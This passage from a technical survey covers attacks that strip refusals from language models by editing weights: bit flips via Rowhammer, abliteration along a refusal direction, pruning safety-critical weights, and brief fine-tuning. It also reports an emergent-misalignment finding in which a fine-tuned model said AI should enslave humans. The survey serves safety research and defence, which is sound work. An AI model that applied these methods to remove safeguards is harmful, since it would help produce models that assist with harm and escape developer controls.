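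They also searched for the most damaging direction, using a version of PGD that rescales the change to a fixed length after each step. Every score they tracked collapsed at the smallest distance they tried. This confirms that the gap between noise and well-aimed changes is large, but it can't confirm the factor of √d because the damage was already complete at the first measurement. An attacker who wants to remove refusals needs a direction that sharply reduces them with little effect on anything else, and this one destroys the model's abilities too.

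Weight changes that remove a model's refusals can come from training data that contains no harmful requests. Chen and colleagues computed one gradient direction from programming examples with hidden security flaws and another from examples without them. Qwen2.5-7B stopped refusing much sooner when its weights were moved along the direction from the flawed code, though its general knowledge held up about equally well along both directions.

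The factor of √d also explains why proofs based on noise are so weak. Chen and colleagues applied randomized smoothing to weights, as Bansal and colleagues had done for watermarks. Both methods require whoever runs the model to add noise. The edge of the basin is 0.003 · √d away, but the proof covers only a small multiple of 0.003, in this case about 0.01. Even the shortest fine-tuning run in the table moved the weights farther than that.

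Larger models withstood more noise. The basin of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion version's, and the half-billion version hardly had one. Chen and colleagues infer that larger models should also resist fine-tuning better. That may hold for well-meant fine-tuning, but doubling a guaranteed distance of 0.01 would make little difference to an attacker. Chen and colleagues also widened the basin of a small GPT-2 model by adding noise to its weights during pre-training. The model then forgot less when they fine-tuned it on ordinary text, mathematics and code, but none of this fine-tuning was an attack.

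Part of the flatness comes from scoring each reply as either a refusal or not, because the probability of a refusal can fall without changing the score. When Chen and colleagues scored probabilities instead of finished answers, they got a smooth curve rather than a flat stretch with sharp edges. But they also found that noise often changed the wording of a refusal without turning it into compliance, so the models were doing more than repeating a fixed sentence.

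Adding noise to a model's weights can even make a jailbreak fail. Peng and colleagues tried six published prompts that had worked on Llama 2. Four worked on their copy, but some slightly altered versions of the model resisted those four much better. They warn that an attacker could respond by tuning the prompt on several noisy copies at once. *Aligned but Fragile*, however, reported that noise made attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeed more often. Both results could be right, since noise may weaken refusals in general and also disrupt prompts tuned to one exact set of weights.

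### Attacks that change chosen predictions

Yannan Liu and colleagues proposed the fault injection attack in 2017. It changes a classifier's weights so that one chosen picture gets the wrong label. Two years later, Pu Zhao and colleagues introduced the fault sneaking attack, which changes the labels of several chosen pictures and tries to leave the labels of the others alone. It looks for the smallest change Δθ that satisfies both demands:

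minimise ‖Δθ‖, so that the chosen inputs get the attacker's labels and the listed others keep theirs

The second demand is the equivalent of preserving a model's capability. An attacker who ignored it could get the chosen pictures mislabeled just by breaking the classifier, but the owner would notice.

For a single layer, the work of Evans and Tanner shows what this demand costs. Without it, the smallest edit has size ‖d‖ / ‖z‖, the required change in the layer's output divided by the size of the layer's input z. To leave the other inputs alone, the edit can use only the part of z that no combination of their signals can reproduce. If z⊥ is that part, the smallest edit becomes

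‖ΔW‖ = ‖d‖ / ‖z⊥‖

If a chosen input's representation at the layer is almost the same as a protected one's, its z⊥ is tiny, and changing its label takes a large edit. If z⊥ is zero, no edit to this layer can change the label and keep the protected outputs exactly the same. High dimension again helps the attacker, because a layer that takes in 4,096 numbers can in principle keep its exact output on up to 4,095 other inputs and still have one direction left for the attack. The edit is only guaranteed to preserve outputs for inputs on the protected list, and the attacker has to know in advance which answers to change.

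In 2020, Siddhant Garg and colleagues used PGD on weights to plant backdoors. A backdoor makes a model behave normally until an input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of a picture, and then give the attacker's chosen answer. Their loss had one part that rewarded the original answers on clean inputs and another that rewarded the attacker's answer on inputs with the trigger. Each step moved the weights to lower the combined loss:

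θᵏ⁺¹ = Π( θᵏ − α · ∇θ L )

The projection Π worked as it does for images, with ε now limiting the change to each weight. The method planted backdoors in both image and language models with small average changes to the weights. Apart from the projection, PGD on weights is ordinary fine-tuning. Someone who has downloaded a model and wants to remove its refusals has no reason to keep the projection, so their attack becomes malicious fine-tuning.

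### An attack that removes a safeguard and keeps the accuracy

Yu, Wang and Gao (2022), in *Adversarial Parameter Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, came closer to the problem of removing refusals. Their attacker wants a classifier that still labels clean pictures correctly but is easy to fool with altered ones. Robustness to altered pictures plays the part of the safeguard, and accuracy on clean ones plays the part of capability. The attack looks for weights that maximise

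accuracy / robustness

and lets each weight change by at most a fixed percentage of its value. It begins by training the network to fail on pictures altered with PGD. It then restores the accuracy on clean pictures while keeping the robustness low.

The main target was VGG19, an image classifier that the researchers had adversarially trained, meaning they had trained it on attacks so that it would resist them later. It labelled 80% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and 45% when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 brightness levels. After random changes of up to 10% to each weight, these figures fell to 78% and 34%. After optimised changes within the same limit, they fell to 77% and 8%. An owner who tested only clean pictures would see almost the same accuracy after either kind of change.

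With a limit of 2%, optimised changes lowered robust accuracy to 38%, hardly better than the 39% from random changes. At 10%, they did about three times as much damage as random changes, far less than √d would suggest. Changes this large take the network well beyond the range of the linear approximation, and the attacker also accepts less damage in order to preserve clean accuracy.

Yu and colleagues also tried sparse changes, in which they exchanged pairs of weights within a matrix. Random exchanges in 12 matrices cut robust accuracy to 20%, but they also cut clean accuracy to 61%, too low to count as a success. Exchanges chosen by optimisation gave 24% robust accuracy and 76% clean accuracy. The optimisation was therefore useful mainly for preserving the network's ordinary abilities, since random exchanges were enough to reduce its robustness.

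### Flipping individual bits

A computer stores each weight as a string of bits, and some bits affect the weight's value far more than others. In a common 8-bit format, the number 5 is 00000101. Flipping the last bit gives 4, while flipping the first gives −123. This is why the budget for a bit-flip attack is measured by the number of bits flipped instead of how far the weights move.

Rakin, He and Fan adapted gradient attacks to this setting in 2019, aiming to raise a classifier's loss as much as possible with as few bit flips as possible. Their search uses gradients to estimate which flips would do the most damage, makes the most harmful one and repeats. With 13 flips among 93 million bits, they cut the accuracy of a ResNet-18 classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, from 69.8% to 0.1%. Flipping 100 random bits lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, so the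 contrast between noise and well-aimed changes also holds when the changes are few instead of small.

Language models are just as fragile. *SBFA* (2025) reports that an attack called GenBFA caused large drops in accuracy by flipping 3 to 10 bits in models stored in 8-bit form. The paper also introduced an attack that needs only one flip and works on integer or floating-point weights. *TFL* (2026), a later paper on targeted bit flips, reports that this single-flip attack severely damaged models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families.

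These attacks break the model, which may suit a saboteur but not somebody who wants answers to harmful requests. PrisonBreak, an attack aimed at refusals, needed fewer than 25 bit flips. An 8-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per weight has 128 billion bits, so this is fewer than one in 5 billion. *On Jailbreaking Quantized Language Models Through Fault Injection Attacks* (2025) points out that after these flips, the model complied with harmful requests without any special prompt. *SilentStriker* (2025) contrasts PrisonBreak, which left general performance largely intact, with GenBFA, whose output was often incoherent and therefore easy to notice. SilentStriker's own attack makes a model's answers wrong but keeps them fluent.

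Removing refusals took more bit flips than wrecking a model, as one would expect when the attacker has to preserve everything else, but it still took remarkably few. Flip counts alone are a poor measure of how easy such an attack is to carry out, because they leave out the work of flipping the bits.

The papers generally assume a hardware weakness called Rowhammer. When a program repeatedly reads one row of a memory chip, electrical disturbance can flip bits in neighbouring rows, including rows the program has no permission to change. An attacker would have to run software on the machine that holds the model, find the weights in its memory and flip the right bits. The search for those bits uses gradients, so the attacker also needs a copy of the weights.

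This limits who would use the attack. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can edit the file, so they don't need Rowhammer. The natural target is an open-weight model that a company runs for other people on a shared server, where the attacker knows the weights but doesn't have permission to change them. Loading a clean copy of the model undoes the damage. Cosmic rays and electrical faults also flip bits, but at random, and the ResNet-18 result suggests that most random flips do little harm.

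### Whether robustness to inputs protects the weights

Tsai and colleagues tested in 2021 whether hardening a network against changes to its inputs or its weights would protect it against both. They used small networks that read handwritten digits, training one normally, one with adversarial training on altered inputs, and one with a penalty for sensitivity to weight changes. They then ran PGD on the input and the weights together for 100 steps, varying the limit on each.

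The network with adversarial training withstood altered inputs but was less robust to weight changes than the ordinary network. The network trained to tolerate weight changes did only slightly better than the ordinary one on altered inputs. Combining adversarial training on inputs with the penalty for weight sensitivity worked best, improving the overall measure of accuracy across all the limits by about 24% over adversarial training alone.

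These were four-layer networks on one easy set of images, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger models. Later results from Yu and colleagues are consistent with the effect, though. Their VGG19 network, which lost most of its robustness when its weights were changed, had been adversarially trained. They did not compare it with an ordinary network, so their experiment shows that adversarial training fails to protect the weights, but not that it makes them more vulnerable.

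A short calculation shows why the two kinds of robustness are related but unequal. Suppose that an attacker changes an input x by δ, and that the first layer multiplies its input by a matrix W. A change to the weights can have exactly the same effect on that input:

(W + ΔW) · x = W · (x + δ), where ΔW = W · δ · xᵀ / ‖x‖²

Here xᵀ is x written as a row, so the product is a matrix, and the size of ΔW is ‖W · δ‖ / ‖x‖. A model that withstood every weight change of that size would also withstand the change to the input. But withstanding the change to the input doesn't guarantee withstanding the weight changes, because an attacker with access to the weights can also edit every later layer, where a change may have effects that no small change to the input could produce.

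Chen and colleagues use this relation to argue that a wider basin should also help against jailbreaks, though they offer it only as a rough guide for language models. Their bound covers swapping a word fragment for a near-duplicate, such as the same word with a leading space, because this changes the first layer's signal very little. Most substitutions change the signal too much for the bound to apply, as do jailbreaks that use odd capitalization to make the model split words differently.

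## Why one weight edit must work on prompts the attacker has not seen

An attacker who alters pictures can compute a new gradient for each one, and the resulting change doesn't have to work on any other picture. Someone who fine-tunes a language model can't work this way, because training it to answer a particular request requires already having the answer. Instead, they train it on requests whose answers they have, or can at least judge, and hope it will then comply with others. This makes the attack a learning problem, so the edit may overfit, working on its training examples but failing on new prompts. It may also change the model's behaviour on prompts unrelated to the attack.

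### Universal perturbations of images

The closest relative among attacks on images is the universal perturbation, a single pattern that changes a classifier's answer on most pictures. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a pattern v that meets two conditions:

‖v‖ ≤ ξ, and adding v changes the label of at least a share q of natural pictures

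The first condition is the usual limit on the pattern's size. The algorithm works through a training set of pictures. Whenever the current pattern fails to change a picture's label, the algorithm adds the smallest change that would succeed, then projects the result back to the permitted size.

"Universal adversarial perturbations" computed a single pattern for each of six well-known image classifiers, using 10,000 training pictures and changing each pixel value by at most 10 brightness levels. Added to 50,000 other pictures, the patterns changed the labels of 78% to 94% of them, at most two percentage points fewer than on the training pictures. A pattern made from only 500 training pictures, fewer than one for each class, changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels.

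To explain this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest label-changing perturbation for each of many pictures. Most of these perturbations lay close to a space of few dimensions, so universal attacks work because different pictures are vulnerable to changes in similar directions. If the directions had been unrelated, no single pattern could have done much better than random noise. On one classifier, a random pattern changed 10% of labels, a random pattern of the same length drawn from the 100 most important directions changed 38%, and the optimised pattern changed 85%.

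A weight edit that removes refusals also works only if harmful prompts have something in common. An attack on a classifier succeeds if it causes any wrong label, but the edited language model has to produce a useful answer, which makes removing refusals harder in that respect.

### How an edit made for one input affects another

As shown earlier, changing a layer's weight matrix W by ΔW = W · δ · xᵀ / ‖x‖² has the same effect on an input x as changing x itself by δ. On a different input x′, the edit adds

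ΔW · x′ = (xᵀx′ / ‖x‖²) · W · δ

Here xᵀx′ is the sum of the products of the two inputs' matching entries, and it measures how much the inputs overlap. The weight edit shifts the layer's output in proportion to an input's overlap with x, while adding δ to the input shifts the output by W · δ whatever the input is.

Suppose that W doubles the first of two entries and leaves the second alone. Let x = (1, 2) and δ = (0.5, 0), so that W · δ = (1, 0). The edit ΔW then has 0.2 and 0.4 in its first row and zeros in its second. Only the first output changes:

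| Input x′ | Overlap xᵀx′ / ‖x‖² | Shift from adding δ | Shift from the weight edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 1) | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| (2, −1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (−1, −2) | −1 | 1 | −1 |

This selectivity helps an attacker if harmful prompts overlap with one another but not with harmless ones. Suppose that the signal for every harmful prompt consists of a shared part and a part of its own, and that the prompts' own parts are perpendicular to one another, as unrelated signals nearly are in high dimensions. Let s be the squared length of the shared part and p that of a prompt's own part. If the attacker builds the edit from the average of k harmful prompts, the individual parts largely average out. A new harmful prompt then gets this fraction of the intended shift:

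s / (s + p/k)

If p is ten times s, an edit built from one prompt has 9% of the intended effect on a new one. With ten prompts it has 50%, and with a hundred it has 91%. The edit has almost no effect on a harmless prompt that lacks the shared part. Real models have many layers and are nonlinear, but the calculation shows how a few dozen examples could be enough to find a feature common to millions of prompts.

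Prompts can act like weight edits. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) studied transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models. A transformer's attention layers mix information from earlier text into the signal for the current word, and an ordinary weight matrix then processes that signal. Deleting the earlier text changes the matrix's input, but a rank-one change to the matrix can make up for the deletion exactly, by the identity above. Dherin and colleagues proved that this is the smallest change that restores the matrix's original output. In a ten-layer transformer trained on regression problems, the edited weights reproduced the original outputs to within about 0.000001. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result and again finds a rank-one update.

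The weight edit equivalent to a prompt is different for every word the model processes. A jailbreak prompt therefore corresponds to a long series of edits, whereas an attacker who changes the stored weights gets only one. Dherin and colleagues tried to replace the series with a single fixed edit, fitted to between 1 and 100 queries. When fitted to few queries, the edit reproduced the right outputs for those queries but did worse on new ones, and the gap narrowed as they added more queries. They ran this test on a one-layer transformer doing regression, so it illustrates overfitting but doesn't establish how many examples a language model would need.

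### The refusal direction

In language models, harmful prompts do share a feature that one edit can act on. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a model, averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other. This gave a candidate direction for each layer and position they examined. They used another 32 instructions of each kind to choose the best one. If r is that direction, scaled to length 1, and a is an activation, then

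a′ = a − r · (rᵀa)

is the same activation with its component along r removed. When the researchers removed this component throughout the model, 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters largely stopped refusing a separate set of 100 harmful instructions. Adding the direction had the opposite effect. One model then refused to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

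Abliteration makes the removal permanent by editing the matrices that write to these activations:

W′ = W − r · rᵀ · W

For an input x, the edited matrix leaves out r · (rᵀWx), the part of the original output along r. The size of this correction varies with the prompt, although the edit is fixed. If a layer writes little along r for a harmless prompt, the edit changes little there. The method needs no gradients and no examples of harmful answers. Arditi and colleagues estimated that it would cost less than $5 in computing for a model with 70 billion parameters.

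They compared this one edit with an attack that searches for a new string of text to append to each request. On 159 harmful requests, the edit succeeded 79.2% of the time on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and 84.3% on one with 14 billion. The appended strings succeeded 79.5% and 83.5% of the time, so a single edit did about as well on these models as a new attack for every request. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the edit did worse, at 22.6% against 34.5%, when the test included the model's system prompt (standing instructions from the developer). Without the system prompt, the edit's score rose to 79.9%. That figure is more relevant here because anyone who holds the weights can leave those instructions out.

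The edit had little effect on general ability. The largest Llama 3 model that Arditi and colleagues edited scored 79.8% on a broad knowledge test, down from 79.9%, and 90.8% on school mathematics, down from 91.2%. Scores on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, fell consistently across models. The researchers suggest that some of its topics, such as conspiracy theories and stereotypes, are close to ones the models would refuse to discuss.

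Later work found that refusal involves more than one direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, describes two of these findings. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones containing infinitely many directions, each of which can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal, and showed that a jailbreak can suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

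*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Each had its own direction, and safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled the rest. Yet steering a model along any of these directions produced the same trade-off between refusing too little and refusing too much. The paper attributes this to a core of internal features that all refusals share, while other features give each kind its style. Removing one direction left several refusal components in place.

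These corrections help explain why abliteration works so widely but sometimes leaves refusals behind. Halloran (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, applied it to six newer models. Abliteration reduced the refusal rate of Llama-3.1-8B from 98.4% to 9.9%, but that of a small Qwen3 reasoning model (one that writes out its reasoning before answering) only from 81.2% to 70.6%.

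### Weights that matter mainly for safety

A model's weights can also be searched directly for the parts that produce refusals. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, scored each weight by

|weight × gradient of the loss for that weight|

which approximates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. They computed one score on refusals of harmful requests and another on ordinary answers, then picked out the weights that mattered for refusals but not for ordinary answers.

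Setting fewer than 3% of the weights to zero in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model made it comply with almost all of 100 harmful requests. Its average accuracy on six ordinary tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% before. Removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 rank-one components in each matrix, or about 2.5%, had a similar effect. LoRA can make this kind of change.

Safety is not fully separate from a model's other abilities. When Wei and colleagues removed the single component that mattered most for safety, without checking whether ordinary answers also relied on it, accuracy fell to 38%. Refusing a request requires some of the same abilities as other tasks, such as understanding the request and writing a grammatical reply.

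A company that offers fine-tuning could freeze the few weights that matter most for safety, but this gave refusals only limited protection when Wei and colleagues tested it. They fine-tuned the model on ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. With no weights frozen, the share of harmful requests the model didn't refuse rose to 53% after 10 examples and 94% after 100. Freezing about two thirds of the weights, starting with the most important for safety, lowered these figures to 23% and 89%. Wei and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safeguard. The small number of safety-critical weights therefore explains the success of direct edits better than it explains the success of fine-tuning.

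### Safety training acts mainly on the first words

It is surprising that ten ordinary instructions should weaken refusals, since they contain no harmful answers. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens (words or word fragments) of a model's answers.

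Researchers sent 330 harmful instructions to the Llama 2 chat model, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version of the model without safety training gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but when the researchers made each of its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. This version had already learned from ordinary text that people who begin this way rarely go on to help. A developer can therefore make a model look safe just by making such openings more likely.

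Qi and colleagues also compared the trained and untrained models' predictions at each position in a set of harmful answers. The predictions differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that. As the researchers supplied more of the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the trained model's rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%.

The usual training methods encourage this shortcut. People who write example answers don't naturally start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never generates a harmful opening, so training rarely penalises what would follow one.

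Fine-tuning reverses the change quickly because the loss is largest where the model and the new examples disagree most. For each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If a safety-trained model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.001 as the first word, the loss for that word is 6.9. A later word with a probability of 0.5 adds only 0.7. Qi and colleagues measured larger losses and gradients on the opening tokens, and fine-tuning changed the predictions there most. They trained the Llama 2 model on 100 harmful examples and tested it along the way:

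| Training steps | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 22.4% |
| 4 | 76.4% |
| 6 | 87.9% |

Ordinary instruction data can push in the same direction, since its answers also begin by helping.

Even when changes to a model's output are shallow, its activations can still distinguish harmful from harmless content after the first sentence. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports an experiment that inserted the marker for the start of the model's turn partway through an answer. The activations at that marker separated the two kinds of content increasingly well as the answer went on, so the model still had the information it needed to refuse but didn't use it.

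*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes current safety training as shallow. It presents a model that assesses the request before producing a token for its decision, and safety training changes the model's predictions throughout the assessment instead of only in the first few tokens. This removes the fixed refusal phrase, which was an easy target. But a later decision isn't necessarily harder to retrain, and an attacker with the weights can train on the assessment too.

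### How few examples are enough

The fine-tuning examples don't need to cover every kind of harm. Gong, Ran and colleagues, in *Safety Misalignment Against Large Language Models*, fine-tuned three models whose developers had used different safety-training methods. Data covering many harmful topics worked best, but data on a single topic also made the models more willing to answer harmful requests on others. We would expect this if refusals of different requests rely partly on the same mechanism.

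Gong and colleagues also introduced an attack that doesn't require training on harmful answers. It trains the model to represent harmful instructions as it originally represented harmless ones, and to keep its representations of harmless instructions unchanged. The model then complied with harmful instructions significantly more often, though less often than when they trained it on harmful answers.

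The smallest reported training set for such an edit is one prompt. In February 2026, Mark Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft announced that they had removed the safeguards of 15 models, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on a single harmful request. Another model graded the answers each model generated, so the researchers didn't supply one themselves. The request was fairly mild, for a fake news story that could cause panic, but the models then complied with harmful requests in other categories too.

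The number of prompts understates the size of the attack, because the graded answers also provide training data. But the result shows that an attacker does not need to collect a broad set of harmful questions and answers. Limiting how many examples customers can upload to a fine-tuning service is also unlikely to stop such attacks.

### Eliciting knowledge and teaching it

All these attacks draw on knowledge that refusal training leaves in place. An attacker needs little data to change one behaviour that the model shows across many prompts, but much more to teach it a body of knowledge it lacks, because learning one fact seldom teaches the model another.

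Prompts show the difference clearly. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (2023), Aleksandar Petrov, Philip Torr and Adel Bibi studied prefix-tuning, which places optimised lists of numbers in front of a prompt. These can take values that no real word has, so a prefix is at least as powerful as a text prompt of the same length. An attention layer outputs a weighted average of the signals it receives, with weights that add up to 1. If the prefix takes a share a of the weight at some position, the output there becomes

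a · v + (1 − a) · t

where v is the prefix's signal and t is what the layer would have produced without it. The prefix adds something in the direction of v and shrinks the rest. It can't change how the layer divides its attention among the words of the prompt itself.

In experiments by Petrov and colleagues, a prefix could select or combine skills that a small transformer had learned in training, but it often failed to teach tasks that required a different pattern of attention and that fine-tuning could teach. They later proved that a prefix can make some specially constructed transformers compute almost anything, so the limit depends on the model. An attacker who holds the weights still has the advantage, because some weight edit can reproduce a prompt's effect at any one word, while many weight edits have no equivalent prompt.

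If teaching a model something new is much harder than eliciting what it already knows, a developer could protect a model by never letting it learn the hazardous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) tested this by filtering text about dangerous biology out of the training data and training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. They were more than ten times as resistant as models with the best defences added after training, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities.

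Rosati and colleagues retested one of these models with several learning rates, and it lasted longer than any of the earlier defences they compared it with. They measured how many training steps it took to pass 60% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology:

| Model | Score before the attack | Steps at learning rate 0.00001 | Steps at learning rate 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no added defence | 48% | 20 | 10 |
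| Llama-3.1-8B after ELM, an unlearning method | 20% | 23 | 20 |
| Filtered *Deep Ignorance* model | 41% | Not reached in 510 | 126 |

A model's score before the attack is a poor guide to how long its defence will last. The unlearned model started below the 25% expected from guessing and recovered in 20 steps, while the filtered model started at 41% and needed about six times as many. The unlearned model evidently still had knowledge that its low score did not show, whereas the filtered model had more left to learn.

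The 126 steps are still far fewer than 10,000, though the two numbers can't be compared directly because the experiments used different training material and settings. The filtered model's advantage may also come partly from differences between the base models, since even its unfiltered version learned poorly at learning rates below 0.00001. The retest supports the claim that filtering works better than unlearning, but it also shows that a well-chosen learning rate can make the advantage much smaller.

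O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use hazardous information when a prompt or a search tool supplied it. Casper and colleagues report that the filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training but discarded many harmless documents. They conclude from the studies so far that filtering can give lasting protection when it covers a whole field of science or engineering. It has not done so for niche scientific topics, or for simple tendencies such as toxicity and the refusal of harmful requests. This fits the distinction between teaching and eliciting, because a model needs very few examples to pick up a tendency.

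OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss-120b also fits this distinction. Scores rose in biology, where the model had refusals to remove, but hardly changed in hacking, where it had none.

### Side effects of an edit that generalizes

An attack that works on unseen harmful prompts may also change behavior the attacker didn't intend to change. Jan Betley and colleagues found an extreme case in 2025, which they named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for flawed code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The code was no safer in those examples,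 so the model seems to have learned something about the intent behind it.

Emergent misalignment is different from the removal of refusals. Betley and colleagues' model still refused harmful requests much more often than a model fine-tuned to comply with them. But Chen and colleagues' experiment with flawed code suggests that the two may overlap inside a model. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues later showed that a low-rank edit can have very broad effects by producing emergent misalignment with a single rank-one LoRA change. They also produced it in models as small as half a billion parameters.

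An attacker who wants a useful assistant also wants to avoid unintended changes to the model. Halloran compared how much fine-tuning and abliteration cause such changes in three standard chat models and their reasoning counterparts. The fine-tuning data had 5,000 examples, 100 (2%) of them malicious. Neither method was clearly better at removing refusals, and each reduced them more on three of the six models. On average, abliteration reduced refusals by 74% on the standard models and 29% on the reasoning models, compared with 62% and 45% for fine-tuning.

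The side effects differed much more. Fine-tuning lowered scores on general tests by an average of 13.4%, and abliteration by 2.2%. Llama-3.1-8B's score for following instructions dropped from 79.9% to 30.9% after fine-tuning but was 80.3% after abliteration. Fine-tuning also increased the share of meeting summaries with factual errors by an average of 41 percentage points, while abliteration reduced it slightly.

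Abliterated models were also more useful for harmful tasks than fine-tuned ones. For all six models, the abliterated version gave more help with cyberattacks, though sometimes by a tiny margin. When one reasoning model was asked to write jailbreaks against Llama-3.1-8B, it succeeded 65% of the time in its original form, 70% after abliteration and 35% after fine-tuning. A model that rarely refuses may therefore still have lost abilities an attacker wants.

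Halloran concludes that abliteration is the more dangerous method, but the comparison is weaker evidence about fine-tuning in general. The other 98% of the fine-tuning examples were passages from books for the model to continue, which does little to teach it to follow instructions or summarise meetings. The training also used a high learning rate and went through the data five times. OpenAI removed the refusals of gpt-oss-120b without lowering its general benchmark scores. Much of the damage Halloran measured may therefore come from that particular data and those settings, and a more careful attacker could probably avoid it.

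## Training a model against a simulated fine-tuning attacker

Filtering dangerous text out of the training data doesn't help developers who want refusals to survive fine-tuning, or whose model has already learned the dangerous material. They can instead use adversarial training, a method from image research in which developers attack the model during training and train it to behave well despite the attack. The method only partly carries over to attacks on weights, because fine-tuning is a much longer and less predictable attack than a small change to an image.

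### Adversarial training on inputs

Mądry and colleagues wrote the task as two nested problems:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

For each picture x, the attacker picks the permitted change δ that raises the loss most. The developer picks the weights θ that make this worst-case loss low on average. In each training round, the developer runs PGD against the current model, then takes an ordinary training step on the altered pictures with their correct labels.

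It isn't obvious that this step lowers the worst-case loss. When the weights change, the best attack changes too, and the training step takes no account of that. Danskin's theorem, from 1967, gives conditions under which the developer can ignore it. If δ* is the worst change for the current weights and no other change is equally bad, then

∇θ [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ] = ∇θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

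The attacker has already found the change that raises the loss most, so adjusting it slightly can barely raise the loss further. For example, a model might have one weight w and loss −w · x, with an attacker who can move the input x = 1 by up to ε = 0.25. For positive w, the worst input is 0.75 and the worst-case loss is −0.75w. Its slope is −0.75, the same as if we held the input fixed at 0.75. For negative w, the worst input is 1.25 and the slope is −1.25. At w = 0, all permitted inputs are equally bad, so the worst-case loss has a kink and no single gradient.

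The theorem requires the permitted region to be compact (closed and bounded) and the gradient with respect to θ to vary continuously. If several changes tie for worst, a step that helps against one may hurt against another. The version in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) handles ties, but only if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) in the weights, which rules out neural networks. Networks with ReLU functions also break the continuity condition at isolated points, though Mądry and colleagues found that training worked reliably anyway.

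In practice, PGD finds a strong attack but not necessarily the worst one. Mądry and colleagues answer that the theorem still applies to a smaller region where that attack is the worst. The gradient is then right for an attacker confined to that region, so training on weak attacks prepares a model only for weak attackers. *Non-convex Min-Max Optimization* (2020) makes the related point that methods based on the theorem work only where the inner maximum takes little computation to find.

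### What changes when the attacker edits weights

Applied directly to weights, adversarial training means minimising the maximum of L(θ + δ) over permitted weight changes δ. Tsai and colleagues call this "not straightforward" because the attacker and defender now both change the same parameters. If δ has a fixed size limit, Danskin's theorem still applies, and several of the defences below rely on that.

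Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model has no limit on how far they can change the weights. If the attacker could reach any weights from any starting point, the worst case would be the same for every θ, so the developer would have nothing to minimise. The set of permitted changes would also be unbounded, which violates one of the theorem's conditions. *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020) has a similar problem with images because it replaces the single worst change with a distribution of changes, and the set of distributions may not be compact.

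A developer therefore has to limit the attacker's effort instead, usually to a number of training steps. The attacked weights are then the result of a training run that starts from θ, and they depend on θ in a complicated way. The attacker also lowers the harmful loss H, the model's average loss on harmful answers, while the developer wants a different loss D, such as the loss on refusals, to be low after the attack. Since the attacker isn't maximising D, a small shift in where the attack ends can change D substantially, so the developer can no longer ignore how the attacker reacts to changes in θ.

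The simplest case is an attack of one step, with step size η:

θ′ = θ − η · ∇H(θ)

If the developer moves θ by a small amount v, the gradient at the starting point changes too, by ∇²H(θ) · v. Here ∇²H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature of the harmful loss. The attacked weights therefore move by v − η · ∇²H(θ) · v, and the developer's gradient is

∇θ D(θ′) = (I − η · ∇²H(θ)) · ∇D(θ′)

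where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. For an attack of t steps, there is one such factor per step:

∇θ D(θₜ) = (I − η · ∇²H(θ₀)) · (I − η · ∇²H(θ₁)) · … · (I − η · ∇²H(θₜ₋₁)) · ∇D(θₜ)

The Hessian of a model with 8 billion weights has 64 billion billion entries. Software can multiply a vector by the Hessian without writing out the matrix, but it has to store or recompute every intermediate set of weights. Developers usually avoid this by treating every factor as the identity matrix I, which drops the curvature. They then compute the gradient of D at the attacked weights and apply it to the original weights.

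### The horizon problem

Even with an exact gradient, the developer can afford to simulate only a short attack, and the real one may be much longer. Suppose that each step closes 1% of the remaining distance to the attacker's goal. After t steps the attacker has covered 1 − 0.99ᵗ of the distance. Now suppose that a defence halves the attacker's speed:

| Attack steps | Distance covered at 1% per step | Distance covered at 0.5% per step |
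|---|---|---|
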